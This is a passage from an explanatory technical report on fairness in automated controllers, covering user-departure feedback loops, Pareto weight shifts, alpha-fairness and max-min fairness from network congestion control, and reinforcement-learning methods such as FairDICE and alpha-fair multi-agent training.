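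nₖ(t + 1) = nₖ(t) × ν(Rₖ) + bₖ

Here nₖ is the number of users in group k, Rₖ is the group's average loss (how badly the system serves it), ν(Rₖ) is the share of users who stay, and bₖ is the number of newcomers. Suppose 1,000 newcomers join each group each round, and the share of users who leave equals the group's error rate. A group with a 5 percent error rate levels off at 20,000 users, and one with a 50 percent error rate levels off at 2,000. The badly served group survives, but it counts for much less in training.

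This can happen even when the groups start out equal. In another of their examples, one group wants a setting of −1, the other wants +1, and the service chooses the average of what its users want. Each user's loss is the squared distance from the setting they want, and a share e^(−loss) of users stays. With equal groups, the setting is 0, everyone has a loss of 1, and 37 percent of each group stay. If the first group happens to have slightly more users, the setting shifts towards −1, so more of that group stay and fewer of the other. The first group's lead grows by about 10 percent a round.

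If dissatisfied users left more readily, so that only 14 percent stayed at the equal setting, the lead would shrink by about a third each round instead of growing, because the equal numbers of newcomers joining each group would outweigh it. But if the loss is the plain distance instead of its square, no pattern of leaving makes equality stable. The best setting jumps to −1 as soon as the first group has a majority, just as the clinic chose the morning session.

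Hashimoto and colleagues tested a remedy that trains on the worst-served cases. It ignores every loss below a threshold and squares the excess above it, so it doesn't require data on who belongs to which group. In a simulated classification task, ordinary training usually began to fail the minority after about 300 rounds, while the remedy kept its accuracy at about 80 percent.

The researchers also built autocomplete systems from tweets in African-American English and Standard American English, and paid 1,000 people to copy out tweets with them. With the remedy, median satisfaction among those copying African-American English tweets rose from 3.7 to 4.0 out of 5, and the share willing to keep using the system rose from 70 to 85 percent. The figures for Standard American English fell slightly. The researchers assigned dialects to participants and used their answers to simulate users leaving,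 so they did not observe real users leaving over time. They warn that the method can treat noisy or malicious data as a neglected minority, and consider it unsuitable for decisions about loans, criminality or admissions.

### When providers leave

Content providers can leave a recommender system too. *Optimizing Long-term Social Welfare in Recommender Systems* (Mladenov, Creager et al., 2020) gives an example with six users and three providers, where each provider needs two users per round to stay. A myopic recommender matches every user to their favourite provider. The third provider gets only one user and leaves, and that user gets nothing from then on.

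A far-sighted recommender moves two users to providers they like almost as much, which keeps all three providers viable. In one numerical example, the myopic rule yields a total of 10.2 in the first round and 8.2 in each later round, while the far-sighted rule yields 9.8 in every round. Protecting the niche user here also increases the summed objective over time.

The same reasoning can also harm an individual user. In a second example, one provider needs ten users, but only nine like it best. The far-sighted recommender keeps it going by sending it a tenth user who prefers a different provider. With the same choice of numbers, the total rises by 0.1 per round, but the tenth user loses 0.8.

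In the researchers' larger simulations, far-sighted planning kept more providers than the myopic rule but still lost some. When some topics were much more popular than others, 42 providers survived on average, compared with 34 under the myopic rule. Survival also depended heavily on how quickly users tired of further recommendations. In one set of runs, the far-sighted method kept about 47 providers when users tired quickly and 34 when they didn't tire at all.

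The result also depends on whether the target is a total or an average. Suppose 90 users get a benefit of 0.9 each and 10 get 0.2. The total is 83 and the average is 0.83. If the ten leave, the total falls to 81 but the average rises to 0.9. A far-sighted controller that maximises the total therefore has some incentive to keep them, provided that doing so doesn't reduce the others' benefits too much. A controller that maximises the average among current users scores higher if it drives them away.

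### What later work found

Later research has extended the departure models and found problems with the remedies. A company may keep retraining until its model and its users stop changing in response to each other. *Addressing Polarization and Unfairness in Performative Prediction* (Jin, Liu and colleagues, 2024) shows that such a stable point can be highly polarised, with much larger losses for one group than for another. Common fairness corrections can fail there and can also disrupt the stability, so the paper proposes new ones designed to preserve both fairness and stability.

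A choice of services doesn't necessarily solve the problem. *Learning from Streaming Data when Users Choose* (2024) presents a training rule under which competing services settle at a local optimum of the total loss across all users. This is good for users overall, but the total can be low even when one group's loss is high. *Dynamics of Learning under User Choice* (2026) proves that services learning only from the users who choose them can become overspecialised, and each may then work badly for everyone else. The paper suggests that a service probe its competitors' models and learn from them.

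Departures can also spread from one side of a platform to the other. According to *Matching of Users and Creators in Two-Sided Markets with Departures* (2024), a recommender that ignores the risk of creators leaving can set off a cascade in which both creators and users leave. *Stay or Stray* (2026) says that most work on popularity bias treats user engagement as independent of the recommender. In its own model, the return rates of majority and niche users change together with the recommender. These results come mostly from mathematical models, so they show how departures could entrench neglect but not how often this happens on real platforms.

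### Missing data

The index calculations above treat each patient's response to a call as already known. A real controller has to learn it, mostly from data on the people it serves.

Suppose each visit to one village reliably gains 10. Visits to a second village would gain 12 on average, but the only two so far fell in a bad week and averaged 8. A controller that always chooses the village with the higher estimated gain will send every later visit to the first. The second village's needs haven't changed and nobody has left, but it stays neglected because only more visits could reveal that the estimate of 8 is too low.

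This error also lowers the total, so a far-sighted controller has a reason to look for it. Suppose the controller treats gains of 6 and 12 in the second village as equally likely. A trial visit lowers the expected gain by 1, from 10 to 9. Half the time, the trial reveals a gain of 12, which adds 2 to every later visit. The expected benefit is 1 per later visit, so the trial is worthwhile if more than one later visit remains.

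Such trials protect a group only if serving it might raise the total. If a trial shows that the second village gains 6, the controller never serves it again. If that village could gain 9.9 at most, the controller has no reason to run even one trial. When results are noisy and later rewards count for less, the best plan eventually stops testing, sometimes after reaching the wrong conclusion.

An Indian maternal-health programme shows how such a gap in the data can arise for sensible reasons. The nonprofit ARMMAN sends women 141 recorded messages during and after pregnancy, and its staff can phone some of those who stop listening. In *Selective Intervention Planning using Restless Multi-Armed Bandits*, Nishtala, Madaan and colleagues (2021) started with 25,169 newly registered women and selected those whom a model predicted would listen little. They dropped anyone who had listened to fewer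 than two messages for more than 30 seconds each in the first sixty days, because ARMMAN knew from experience that these women's listed phone numbers often belonged to someone else. That left 6,563 women for a trial.

Of the women assigned to receive phone calls, 37.6 percent went on to listen to the messages regularly, compared with 23.3 percent of those not assigned calls. The researchers then used the trial data to build a restless-bandit system for choosing whom to phone. But the trial produced no evidence about how a call affects the women the researchers had excluded, some of whom may have wanted the messages but rarely had the family's phone. Nishtala and colleagues do not describe this as a feedback loop, and it becomes one only if later versions of the system keep the same exclusion and learn from the resulting calls.

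In some programmes the controller also loses track of the condition of anyone it doesn't serve. *Collapsing Bandits and Their Application to Public Health Interventions*, by Mate, Killian and colleagues, is the source of the algorithm used in several of the simulations above. In its model, the controller observes a patient's state only when somebody calls. Without a call, it can't distinguish a patient who gets worse for an unexpected reason from one who doesn't.

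The gap is harder to close once neglected users leave. Hashimoto and colleagues note that no algorithm can limit the harm to a group that has almost vanished from the data. Mladenov and colleagues trace some unfair recommendations to too little exploration of what niche users want. A controller designed for long-term results would have to start exploring those preferences before the users leave.

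### Shifting weights

A controller can also shift its priorities as part of the plan that its stakeholders preferred at the outset. The AI researchers Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell proved in 2017 that this happens when stakeholders hold different beliefs about the future and each judges policies by its own beliefs. A Pareto-optimal policy then gives more weight over time to the stakeholders whose predictions come true.

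Suppose two villages share a controller for their water supply. Village A thinks each day has an 80 percent chance of rain, and village B thinks 40 percent. Under an even split, each village gets half the control. Under an alternative plan, A gets full control if it rains tomorrow, and B does if it doesn't. By their own forecasts, A expects 80 percent of the control and B expects 60 percent. Both prefer this plan to the even split, so the even split is not Pareto-optimal.

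Over many days, the plan maximises a weighted sum of what each village expects. After a sequence of weather h, each village's weight has become

starting weight × the probability that the village gave to h

Each rainy day doubles A's weight relative to B's, because A gave rain an 80 percent chance and B gave it 40. Each dry day divides A's relative weight by three, because A gave dry weather a 20 percent chance and B gave it 60. If the villages start with equal weights and it rains on 24 of the first 30 days, A's weight is then about 23,000 times B's. From then on, when the villages want different things, A gets its way unless B has vastly more at stake.

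Planning further ahead doesn't prevent this, because the shift is part of the long-term plan both villages judged best at the start. A controller that returned to equal weights every morning would avoid the shift, but both villages would have expected less from it. B loses influence regardless of how much water it needs. If B forecast badly because it had no rain gauge, the plan would make an existing disadvantage worse.

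The shift isn't always permanent, since ten dry days in a row would restore B's lead. But a village that had given zero probability to something that then happened would permanently lose all its weight. Under the theorem, the relative weights move only if the designer values each party's outcomes according to that party's own beliefs. If the controller uses one forecast for everybody, the probabilities cancel and the relative weights stay fixed.

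## Alpha-fairness and max-min fairness

Under a summed objective, planning further ahead protects people only when neglecting them would lower the total. The other remedy is to change the objective. Network engineers developed the standard ways to do this between about 1980 and 2000, when they had to decide how fast each computer on a shared network should send data.

### Sharing a congested network

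Data sent between two computers crosses a series of links, each with a limit on how much it can carry per second. Data that never arrives still takes up room on the links it crosses first. *Rate adaptation, Congestion Control and Fairness* (Le Boudec, 2021) gives an example in which two senders share a link that carries 110 kilobits a second. The first sends 100 and could deliver all of it. The second sends 1,000, although its last link can carry only 10. The shared link cuts both streams to a tenth, so the first sender delivers 10, and the second gets 100 through but can deliver only 10 of it. If the second sender slowed to 10, it would still deliver 10, and the first could deliver 100.

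In a large network this waste can bring delivery close to zero, and such a collapse happened on the Internet in the mid-1980s. Congestion control makes senders slow down in time to prevent it, but somebody has to decide who slows down. Suppose a network has two links in a row, each carrying 10 megabits a second. One long connection crosses both links, one short connection uses only the first, and nine short connections use only the second. If the long connection gets x, the short ones can use the remaining 10 − x on each link, so the total is

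x + (10 − x) + (10 − x) = 20 − x

The total is greatest when the long connection gets nothing.

### Max-min fairness

Equal shares would give all eleven connections 1 megabit each, because ten of them use the second link. But the first link would then carry only 2 of its 10 megabits, and its short connection could have 9 megabits without reducing any other connection's share.

*Max-min fairness* keeps the protection and avoids the waste. An allocation is max-min fair if nobody can gain without a loss to someone who has as little or less. A simple procedure, known as water-filling, finds it:

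1. Start everyone at zero and raise all the shares at the same pace.
2. When a link fills up, freeze the share of every connection that uses it.
3. Keep raising the other shares until every connection has frozen.

In the example, the second link fills when every connection has 1 megabit, which freezes the long connection and nine short ones. The last short connection rises to 9, which fills the first link. The total is 19, only 1 below the maximum.

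The procedure works because each connection freezes on a full link where no other connection has a higher rate. Its rate could then rise only by lowering that of a connection with an equal or lower rate, which the definition forbids. Le Boudec proves that a network like this has exactly one max-min fair allocation and that water-filling always finds it.

Real networks can reach max-min fair rates without a central calculation. The rates settle there if each link serves its connections in turn (round-robin scheduling) and each sender waits for acknowledgements before sending more. But every link has to take part, and most other methods require messages between the links and the senders.

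### Proportional fairness

Max-min fairness ignores how many resources it takes to serve each party. Suppose four links in a row each carry 10 megabits, with one long connection across all four and one short connection on each. Max-min fairness gives each of the five connections 5 megabits, for a total of 25. Yet taking 1 megabit from the long connection would free 1 megabit for each of the four short ones.

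The Cambridge mathematician Frank Kelly proposed *proportional fairness*, which compares gains and losses as percentages. An allocation is proportionally fair if no change to it would make the percentage gains add up to more than the percentage losses. If every connection starts with 5 megabits, taking 1 from the long connection cuts its share by 20 percent and raises each of the four short ones by 20 percent, so equal shares are not proportionally fair. When the long connection has 2 and the short ones have 8, taking another 1 cuts the long connection's share by 50 percent and raises each of the others by 12.5 percent. The gains and losses now balance, so this allocation, which totals 34 megabits, is the proportionally fair one.

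A small change in a number's logarithm approximately equals its percentage change, so the proportionally fair allocation maximises the sum of the logarithms of everyone's benefits. *Altruism and Fair Objective in Mixed-Motive Markov Games* (2026) explains that this allocation also maximises the product of those benefits, which economists call Nash welfare.

*Rate control in communication networks* (Kelly, Maulloo and Tan, 1998) presents algorithms that reach this allocation while each sender adjusts only its own rate. In one version, a sender keeps raising its rate by a fixed amount and cuts it in proportion to both its current rate and the congestion signals from the links it crosses. The rate settles where the increases and cuts cancel out, so a sender that receives four times the congestion signal settles at a quarter of the rate. This is why the long connection gets 2 megabits and the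 short ones get 8.

If all the connections crossed just one link, they would receive the same signal and get equal rates, as they would under max-min fairness. The two rules differ only when serving some parties takes more resources than serving others.

### The alpha-fair family

Mo and Walrand (2000), in *Fair End-to-End Window-Based Congestion Control*, brought both rules into one family, now called *alpha-fairness*. The controller maximises the sum of U(x) over all parties, where x is a party's benefit and

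U(x) = x^(1−α) / (1 − α), if α is not 1

U(x) = log x, if α = 1

At α = 0 the objective is the plain sum of benefits, and at α = 1 it is proportional fairness. When α is above 1, x^(1−α) falls as x rises, but dividing by 1 − α, which is negative, reverses this, so more benefit always scores higher.

The slope of U, x^(−α), is the weight the objective puts on a small extra benefit to someone who already has x. If one person has a tenth as much as another, the same small benefit to the poorer person counts 10^α times as much. That is about 3 times at α = 0.5, 10 times at α = 1 and 100 times at α = 2.

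When α = 2, the controller minimises the sum of 1/x, where 1/x is the time needed to send one unit of data at rate x. Virtamo, in *Teletraffic Theory / Fairness*, lists this case as minimising potential delay.

As α grows without limit, the optimal allocation approaches max-min fairness. Suppose one person has 1 unit and a million others have 1.1 each. A small gain for the first person counts 1.1^α times as much as the same gain for one of the others. Once α passes about 145, that factor exceeds a million, so giving the first person a small amount raises the objective even if each of the million loses the same amount. Mo and Walrand's proof uses the same idea: if someone could still gain at the expense of better-off parties, the change would raise the objective for a large enough α, however many parties lost by it.

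Mo and Walrand also showed how senders can reach these allocations without messages from the links. Each sender estimates how many of its own packets are waiting in queues along the route and adjusts how much it sends to keep that number at a target. For proportional fairness, the target is constant. For a higher α, slower senders have higher targets, which gives them a larger share of the link. Mo and Walrand considered the version for higher α mainly of theoretical interest because the changing queues made it hard to use.

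Machine learning researchers have since adopted the formula from networking. *α-fair heterogeneous agent reinforcement learning* (2026) uses it as the training objective for a group of learned agents.

### The two sites again

In the earlier example, a controller divides one hour between a site that yields 10 units an hour and a site that yields 1. A site with yield y and time t gets a benefit of yt. At the best split, an extra moment must be worth the same at both sites, so y × (yt)^(−α) must be equal for both. Solving for t shows that each site's time is proportional to

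y^((1−α)/α)

*Fair Prophets* (Dütting, Feldman and Molina, 2026) proves this rule for any number of parties when α is between 0 and 1, and the same calculation works for higher values.

| α | Minutes at first site | Minutes at second site | Benefit at first site | Benefit at second site | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (plain sum) | 60 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 54.5 | 5.5 | 9.09 | 0.09 | 9.18 |
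| 1 (proportional fairness) | 30 | 30 | 5 | 0.5 | 5.5 |
| 2 | 14.4 | 45.6 | 2.40 | 0.76 | 3.16 |
| Infinity (max-min fairness) | 5.5 | 54.5 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 1.82 |

At α = 1 the exponent is zero, so the sites get equal time regardless of their yields. The more productive site gets more time when α is below 1 and less when α is above 1. Going from proportional to max-min fairness raises the second site's benefit by 0.41 and lowers the first site's by 4.09. The formula doesn't determine whether that trade-off is worth making, so someone has to choose α on other grounds.

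Any α above 0 also removes the sudden jump in allocation that a plain sum produces when the yields are nearly equal. With yields of 10 and 9.99, maximizing the sum gives the second site no time, but α = 0.5 gives it less than a second short of half the hour.

When the controller can divide the hour into arbitrarily small parts, as it can here, every site gets more than zero for any α above 0. As with the square root earlier, this is because the weight x^(−α) grows without limit as x approaches zero.

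The share can still be tiny. At α = 0.5, the second site gets 0.09 units. At α = 0.1, the exponent is 9, and the second site gets about a billionth of the hour, or 3.6 microseconds. That is too short for a nurse to make a visit, so in practice the site would get nothing. A share of the time also doesn't limit the wait between turns, because 5.5 minutes in every hour is the same share as 5.5 days in every 60 days.

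### Jain's index

Engineers often summarise how evenly a system shares something with *Jain's index*. Jain, Chiu and Hawe, at the computer company Digital Equipment Corporation, proposed it in *A Quantitative Measure of Fairness and Discrimination for Resource Allocation* (1984). If n parties receive x₁ to xₙ, none of them negative, the index is

J = (x₁ + … + xₙ)² / (n × (x₁² + … + xₙ²))

The index is 1 when everyone has the same amount and 1/n when one party has everything. If k of the n parties share equally and the rest get nothing, it is k/n, so if 10 people out of 100 split 20 dollars equally, the index is 0.1. It doesn't depend on the unit, so dollars and cents give the same answer.

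Mo and Walrand simulated five connections with different delays over a shared link. Under TCP Reno, a standard Internet method at the time, the connections' throughput ranged from 2,159 to 6,723, and the index was 0.83. Under Mo and Walrand's proportionally fair method, throughput ranged from 3,479 to 4,373, the index was 0.99, and total throughput was about 2 percent higher.

The index is a poor test for starvation. If 99 people share equally and one gets nothing, the index is 0.99. For the two sites under proportional fairness, it is only 0.60, although neither site starves. The index also depends on what the designer chooses to measure, which Jain and colleagues deliberately left open. The same two-site allocation scores a perfect 1 if x is time instead of benefit.

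The index is also an unsafe training target. Hall and colleagues compare an outcome where two people's losses are 1 and 2 with one where both losses are 3. The first is better for both people, but the index ranks the second higher because the losses are equal. Alpha-fairness avoids this mistake because its score always rises when everyone gains.

### Choices that the controller cannot divide

The guarantee against zero shares depends on being able to give each group a small amount. Suppose the clinic from the earlier example must choose once and for all between morning sessions, worth 1 unit to each of 95 patients, and evening sessions, worth 10 units to each of the five shift workers. Whichever it chooses, the group that needed the other sessions gets nothing.

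At α = 0.5, the morning schedule scores 190 and the evening schedule about 32, so the shift workers still get nothing. At α = 1 or more, a benefit of zero scores minus infinity, and both schedules leave somebody at zero, so they tie. Neither schedule is max-min fair, because under each one the people with nothing could gain at the expense of people who have more. Le Boudec notes that a max-min fair allocation always exists when the set of possible allocations is closed and bounded and contains every mixture of any two of its members.

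Alternating between schedules makes such mixtures possible, as long as the objective scores each person's average over the year rather than each week separately. Under proportional fairness, the best schedule is then the one considered earlier, with one evening session every 20 weeks, which matches the shift workers' share of the patients. Under max-min fairness, it is one evening session every 11 weeks, for an average weekly total of 90.9 instead of 95. Max-min fairness reduces the total far less here than it did with the two sites, because few people need the evening sessions and each gains a lot from them.

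A lottery can also make an indivisible choice look fair. Suppose a coin toss decides which of the two sites gets the whole hour. The expected benefits are 5 and 0.5, which are the proportionally fair amounts, but one site is sure to get nothing. Dütting and colleagues therefore distinguish between applying the formula to each party's expected benefit and applying it to each actual outcome, then averaging the scores. The coin toss does well under the first objective but, at α = 1, gets the worst possible score under the second.

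Indivisibility matters less when the controller allocates many small pieces. Deng, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Achieving α-Fairness in Clustered Cell-Free Networking*, split a wireless network into subnetworks and assigned each user wholly to one of them. In simulations, applying alpha-fairness to the subnetworks' capacities raised the smallest capacity by up to 45 percent compared with existing methods and reduced total capacity by about 5 percent. Because the formula used each subnetwork's combined capacity, it protected subnetworks but not individual users, and a user in a well-served subnetwork could still get very little.

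### People whom service barely helps

Sometimes nothing the controller does can raise a party's benefit. Suppose a flood cuts off a third village, so that time spent on it yields nothing. When α is 1 or more, every plan then scores minus infinity, so the objective cannot rank plans for the other two villages. Maximising the lowest benefit has the same problem, because the lowest benefit is always zero. Water-filling avoids this by freezing the third village at zero and continuing with the other two. A designer who uses the α-fairness formula has to leave the village out and remember to put it back when the road reopens.

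A village that gains very little from service creates the opposite problem. If the third village gains only 0.01 units per hour of service, max-min fairness spends more than 59 minutes of each hour there, and all three villages end up with about 0.01 units. Proportional fairness gives each village 20 minutes, which yields 3.33, 0.33 and 0.003 units respectively. At α = 0.5, the third village gets about three seconds. A high α can therefore give up nearly everyone's benefit for a stakeholder the controller can hardly help, while a low α can leave that stakeholder with almost no service.

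### What the formula assumes

Alpha-fairness requires non-negative benefits, because negative numbers have no real logarithm or square root. Many controllers learn from penalties, such as the traffic light's reward of minus the number of cars queuing, which the formula can't use directly. A designer could subtract each driver's wait from, say, ten minutes and treat the remainder as the benefit, but the results would depend on the choice of ten minutes.

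The formula also needs a meaningful zero point for benefit. Suppose both sites already have 1 unit from another source, and the designer counts it. Proportional fairness then gives the second site 3 minutes instead of 30. If both already have 2 units, the second site gets no time at all, even though α is 1. Neither site's total benefit is now near zero, where the logarithm is steepest, so giving the second site time raises the objective by less. Programmers can cause the same effect by accident if they add a large enough constant to every benefit to avoid taking the logarithm of zero. With these yields, any constant above about 1.1 units leaves the second site with no time.

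Measuring losses instead of benefits can also reintroduce starvation. For the solar producers on an overloaded power line, Hall and colleagues also consider a rule that minimises the largest loss to any producer. Suppose three producers could supply 10, 10 and 3 kilowatts, but the line can carry only 8. Under this rule, the two large producers lose 6 each and the small one loses all 3, so it sells nothing. Proportional fairness, applied to what each producer sells, gives all three about 2.7 kilowatts. Hall and colleagues point out that proportional fairness never cuts a producer off entirely.

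Every member of the family except proportional fairness requires units that are comparable between people. Recording the second site's benefit in a unit a hundred times smaller changes its recorded yield from 1 to 100. A plain sum then gives that site the whole hour instead of none, while max-min fairness cuts its time from 54.5 minutes to 5.5. Proportional fairness still gives each site 30 minutes, because multiplying a benefit by 100 only adds a constant to its logarithm.

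A designer who chooses proportional fairness (α = 1) can do without a common unit, but must still decide what counts as having nothing for each person. *A Welfarist Perspective on Fair Generation Curtailment* (2026) cites a classic impossibility result. When each person's scale has both an arbitrary unit and an arbitrary zero, no continuous welfare function can meet the basic conditions for a consistent ranking, such as preferring an outcome that is better for everyone.

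## Training a controller on a fair objective

Choosing α defines the controller's objective but not how to train it. Standard reinforcement learning algorithms maximize a sum of rewards, and rewriting a fair objective as such a sum can cause starvation again.

### Why standard training needs a sum

Suppose a nurse can visit one of two villages today. A visit would add 3 units to village A's total benefit for the year or 2 units to village B's. Proportional fairness maximises the product of the two totals, so the choice depends on what each village has already had. If A has had 6 units and B has had 2, visiting A makes the product 9 × 2 = 18 and visiting B makes it 6 × 4 = 24, so the nurse should go to B. If A has had 2 units and B has had 6, visiting A makes the product 5 × 6 = 30 and visiting B makes it 2 × 8 = 16, so the nurse should go to A. Under a plain sum, the nurse goes to A in both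 cases, because that visit adds more regardless of the past totals.

Standard algorithms rely on this property of sums. They learn the value of each state, meaning the best total the controller can expect from that point on, through the *Bellman equation*:

V(s) = the highest value, over all actions a, of [r(s, a) + γ × expected V(next state)]

The Bellman equation splits the total reward into the current reward and everything that comes later, so the controller can choose an action without a record of how it reached its present state. *Achieving Fairness in Multi-Agent MDP Using Reinforcement Learning* (Ju, Ghosh and Shroff, 2024) points out that the split works only if the objective is linear in each party's return. The logarithm of the sum of past and future benefits, for example, doesn't separate into a past part and a future part.

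A designer might try to get around this by applying the welfare function to each step's benefit and adding up the results. Suppose a controller gives each minute to one of the two sites from the earlier example, where the first yields ten times as much as the second. If it scores each minute by the square root of the benefit, a minute at the first site scores about 3.2 times as much as one at the second, so the first site gets every minute. Applying the same function (α = 0.5) to the hour's totals would give the second site 5.5 minutes. Logarithms also fail when applied to each minute, because one site always gets nothing and every plan therefore scores minus infinity.

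### Choosing frequencies instead of actions

Ju and colleagues avoid the Bellman equation by choosing how often the controller takes each action in each state. If q(s, a) is that frequency, party i's expected return is a plain sum:

Vᵢ = Σ q(s, a) × rᵢ(s, a)

The welfare function is then concave in the frequencies, and standard optimisation software can maximise it efficiently. The probability that the policy takes an action in a given state is the action's frequency in that state divided by the state's total frequency.

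Under a fair objective, the best policy may have to choose its actions at random. *FairDICE* gives an example with one decision and two parties, where the first action yields (1, 4) and the second yields (3, 1). A controller that maximises the sum always takes the first action, for a total of 5, and leaves the first party with 1. The proportionally fair policy, which maximises the product of the two expected returns, takes the first action 58 percent of the time and the second 42 percent. The expected returns are 1.83 and 2.75, so the worse-off party gains 83 percent and the total falls by 8 percent. Taking either action every time would give a lower product.

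The weights have to keep changing as the policy changes, because no fixed set reliably leads to the fair policy. At the fair solution, each party's weight is 1 divided by its return, or about 0.55 and 0.36. With those weights both actions score exactly 2, so an algorithm that maximises the weighted sum could settle on either the 58–42 mix or taking the first action every time.

Ju and colleagues' example of two jobs competing for one machine is similar to that of the two sites. Maximising the sum can leave the job that adds less to it waiting indefinitely.

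The controller usually has to learn how its environment works while it runs. In Ju and colleagues' algorithm, it acts as if rewards are as favourable as its data so far allow, which leads it to try actions it has little data on. They prove an upper bound on its total shortfall from the best fair policy, and this bound grows roughly with the square root of the number of episodes. With 100 times as many episodes, the bound on the average shortfall per episode is about a tenth as large.

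This guarantee assumes that every party gets at least a small return, ε, whatever the controller does. The bound on the shortfall is proportional to ε^(−α). If ε is 0.01, that factor is 100 at α = 1 and 10,000 at α = 2, so the guarantee is weakest when somebody could end up with almost nothing.

### Fair on average or fair in fact

Both papers apply the welfare function to each party's *expected* return, so steady sharing scores the same as the single coin toss described earlier. For example, if a mobile clinic has 100 days to divide between two villages, alternating between them gets the same score as tossing a coin once to decide which village gets all 100 days.

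Scoring the actual outcomes separates the two plans. With square roots, the coin toss scores √100 + √0 = 10, while alternating scores √50 + √50 ≈ 14.1. The average score of actual outcomes can never exceed the score of the expected outcome, and *FairDICE* describes methods that maximise the average score as working with a lower bound on the other. Each village lives through only one run, so the average score of actual outcomes is more relevant to starvation.

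Tossing a coin every morning is much safer than tossing it once. With daily tosses, each village gets between 40 and 60 days about 96 percent of the time. Even so, a given village has a better-than-even chance of going six days in a row without a visit at some point.

A controller that stores where it went yesterday can alternate and avoid these gaps. If it has no record of past visits and nothing else changes, its state is the same every morning, so it can only randomise.

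Memory also makes the Bellman equation usable again. If the state includes what each party has received so far, the controller can treat the welfare of the final totals as one reward at the end of the run. However, this greatly increases the number of states. With ten parties and 100 possible totals for each, every original state becomes 10²⁰ states.

### Weighting rewards by past returns

Listing a frequency for every state and action is also impractical in large problems. The most common repair keeps the ordinary training algorithm and repeatedly changes the reward:

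1. Run the current policy for a batch of episodes.
2. Estimate each party's average return, V.
3. Multiply each party's rewards by V^(−α) and add up the results.
4. Adjust the policy to make actions with high weighted rewards more likely.
5. Repeat with the new policy.

The weight V^(−α) is the slope of the alpha-fair formula at V. By the chain rule, a small change in the policy changes the fair objective by the sum of the changes in the parties' returns, each multiplied by that party's weight. Each update is therefore a small step on a weighted sum of the returns, with weights that apply only to that step.

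With the two sites and α = 1, training that starts by giving the first site 90 percent of the turns would go as follows:

| Share of turns at first site | Average returns | Weights | Weighted value of a turn at first site | Weighted value of a turn at second site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 9 and 0.1 | 0.11 and 10 | 1.1 | 10 |
| 70% | 7 and 0.3 | 0.14 and 3.3 | 1.4 | 3.3 |
| 50% | 5 and 0.5 | 0.2 and 2 | 2 | 2 |

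Training keeps moving turns to the second site until a turn is worth the same at both, which happens at an even split.

The method is least reliable when a stakeholder is close to starving. Suppose a batch has only ten turns and the second site has a 10 percent chance of getting each one. About a third of such batches would give that site no turns, so its estimated return would be zero and its weight infinite. A higher α also magnifies smaller errors. Overestimating a return by a factor of two halves the weight at α = 1 and quarters it at α = 2.

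A common safeguard is to add a constant to every return before applying the formula. *α-fair heterogeneous agent reinforcement learning* does this to keep the returns positive. But a large enough constant removes the protection against zero shares, as the two sites showed.

In *Bringing Fairness to Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning for Network Utility Optimization*, Chen, Wang and Lan adjust the weights during a run. They multiply each party's reward by the slope of the welfare function at that party's average reward so far, so a party that has fallen behind counts for more. Because the adjusted reward depends on past rewards, their proofs include the record of those rewards in the state. They show that training settles at a point where no small change to the policy would improve the fair objective, although a very different policy might still be better. They applied the method to wireless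 scheduling and video streaming.

A long-run average responds slowly to recent neglect. If a party gets regular service for 10,000 steps and then nothing for 100, its average falls by about 1 percent, so at α = 1 its weight rises by about 1 percent. Return weighting can correct long-run shares, but it doesn't limit how long any party waits.

### Learning from stored data

Trial and error on real patients or drivers can be unacceptable, so some controllers learn only from records of past decisions. The *FairDICE* algorithm learns one weight for each party and one for each recorded action, then imitates the recorded actions in proportion to the actions' weights. Its setting β controls how strongly it penalises departures from the recorded behaviour. This penalty also removes the tie in the two-action example, so the fair objective and a sum with the right weights have the same single best policy.

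The researchers tested the algorithm on a grid of four rooms. The agent starts in one room, and each of the other three contains a goal that represents one party's interest. The data came from 300 runs in which the agent moved at random. Training on the sum of the goals' returns produced a policy that favoured the nearest goal, with a total return of 0.086 and a Jain's index of 0.500. Training on proportional fairness produced a total about 5 percent lower, 0.082, and an index of 0.996. If the reported scores all describe the same average returns, the worst-served goal's return was about 0.00002 under the sum and about 0.025 under the fair objective.

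In *[Re] FairDICE*, Adema, Galliamov and colleagues (2026) reproduced the grid results exactly after they obtained the original code. They also found an error in the code for the harder tests, in which simulated robots balance goals such as speed and saving energy. The error gave every recorded action the same weight, so the algorithm copied the data and its fairness objective had no effect on the policy. The original authors confirmed the error.

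Adema and colleagues suggest that the faulty results had still looked good because the policies that generated the recorded data mostly behaved alike, so copying them already produced a reasonable balance. After the correction, the algorithm clearly beat plain copying on one dataset and did about as well on most of the others, but only with a well-chosen β. Most values of β made it worse than copying, and there was no clear pattern to which values worked. Finding a good value may take trial runs, which learning from recorded data is supposed to avoid.

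Adema and colleagues also tested biased data. When the recorded visits to the three goals were split 80–10–10, the fair objective still did much better than the sum, but Jain's index peaked between 0.7 and 0.8, compared with about 0.9 for balanced data. In another simulation, a government distributed benefits among 100 people in five groups, and groups that had done well in the past got better options later. The algorithm came close to a fair policy when it learned from random decisions, but failed when it learned from biased ones. An organisation whose previous controller had starved a group would have biased records.

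The corrected algorithm could handle individual runs with negative returns, because it applies the logarithm only to the expected return. By the same reasoning, it would also handle individual runs in which somebody gets nothing.

### Several agents learning together

*α-fair heterogeneous agent reinforcement learning* extends return weighting to systems of several agents, each with its own policy and reward. The agents update their policies one at a time, in random order, and a limit on the size of each update keeps the estimates reliable. The algorithm estimates how much better or worse than usual each action would be for every agent. It then divides each agent's estimate by (that agent's expected return + the constant)^α and adds up the results.

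The paper proves that, in the idealised version of the method, the fair objective never falls from one round to the next. The policies approach a Nash equilibrium, where no agent could raise the shared objective by changing its own policy alone, though a coordinated change by several agents might. The proof doesn't fully cover the practical versions because they use approximations.

The researchers tested the algorithms in two simulated games. In Harvest, agents pick apples that grow back only if enough remain. In CleanUp, some agents must spend time cleaning a river for apples to grow, while others eat them. As baselines, the researchers trained the same algorithms on the sum of all agents' rewards.

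In Harvest, the fair versions collected slightly more apples than the sum-trained ones and shared them more equally. No policy can collect more apples than the best policy for the sum objective, so the sum-trained agents had probably not found that policy, as in the crop-harvesting experiment described earlier. In CleanUp, the fair versions collected barely more apples than the sum-trained ones, and an earlier proportionally fair algorithm by the same researchers seemed to do better than both.

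The main comparison measured inequality with the Gini index, which is 0 when everyone has the same amount. A lower index means the apples were more evenly spread, but it doesn't measure how many the worst-off agent got.

In these tests, raising α from 0.5 to 1 made outcomes more equal, but training became unstable above 1, where the objective is closer to max-min fairness. At those values, the weights of successful agents shrink towards zero, and the agent that is learning worst dominates the updates. If that agent fails to explore or gets stuck, the whole group's training becomes erratic.

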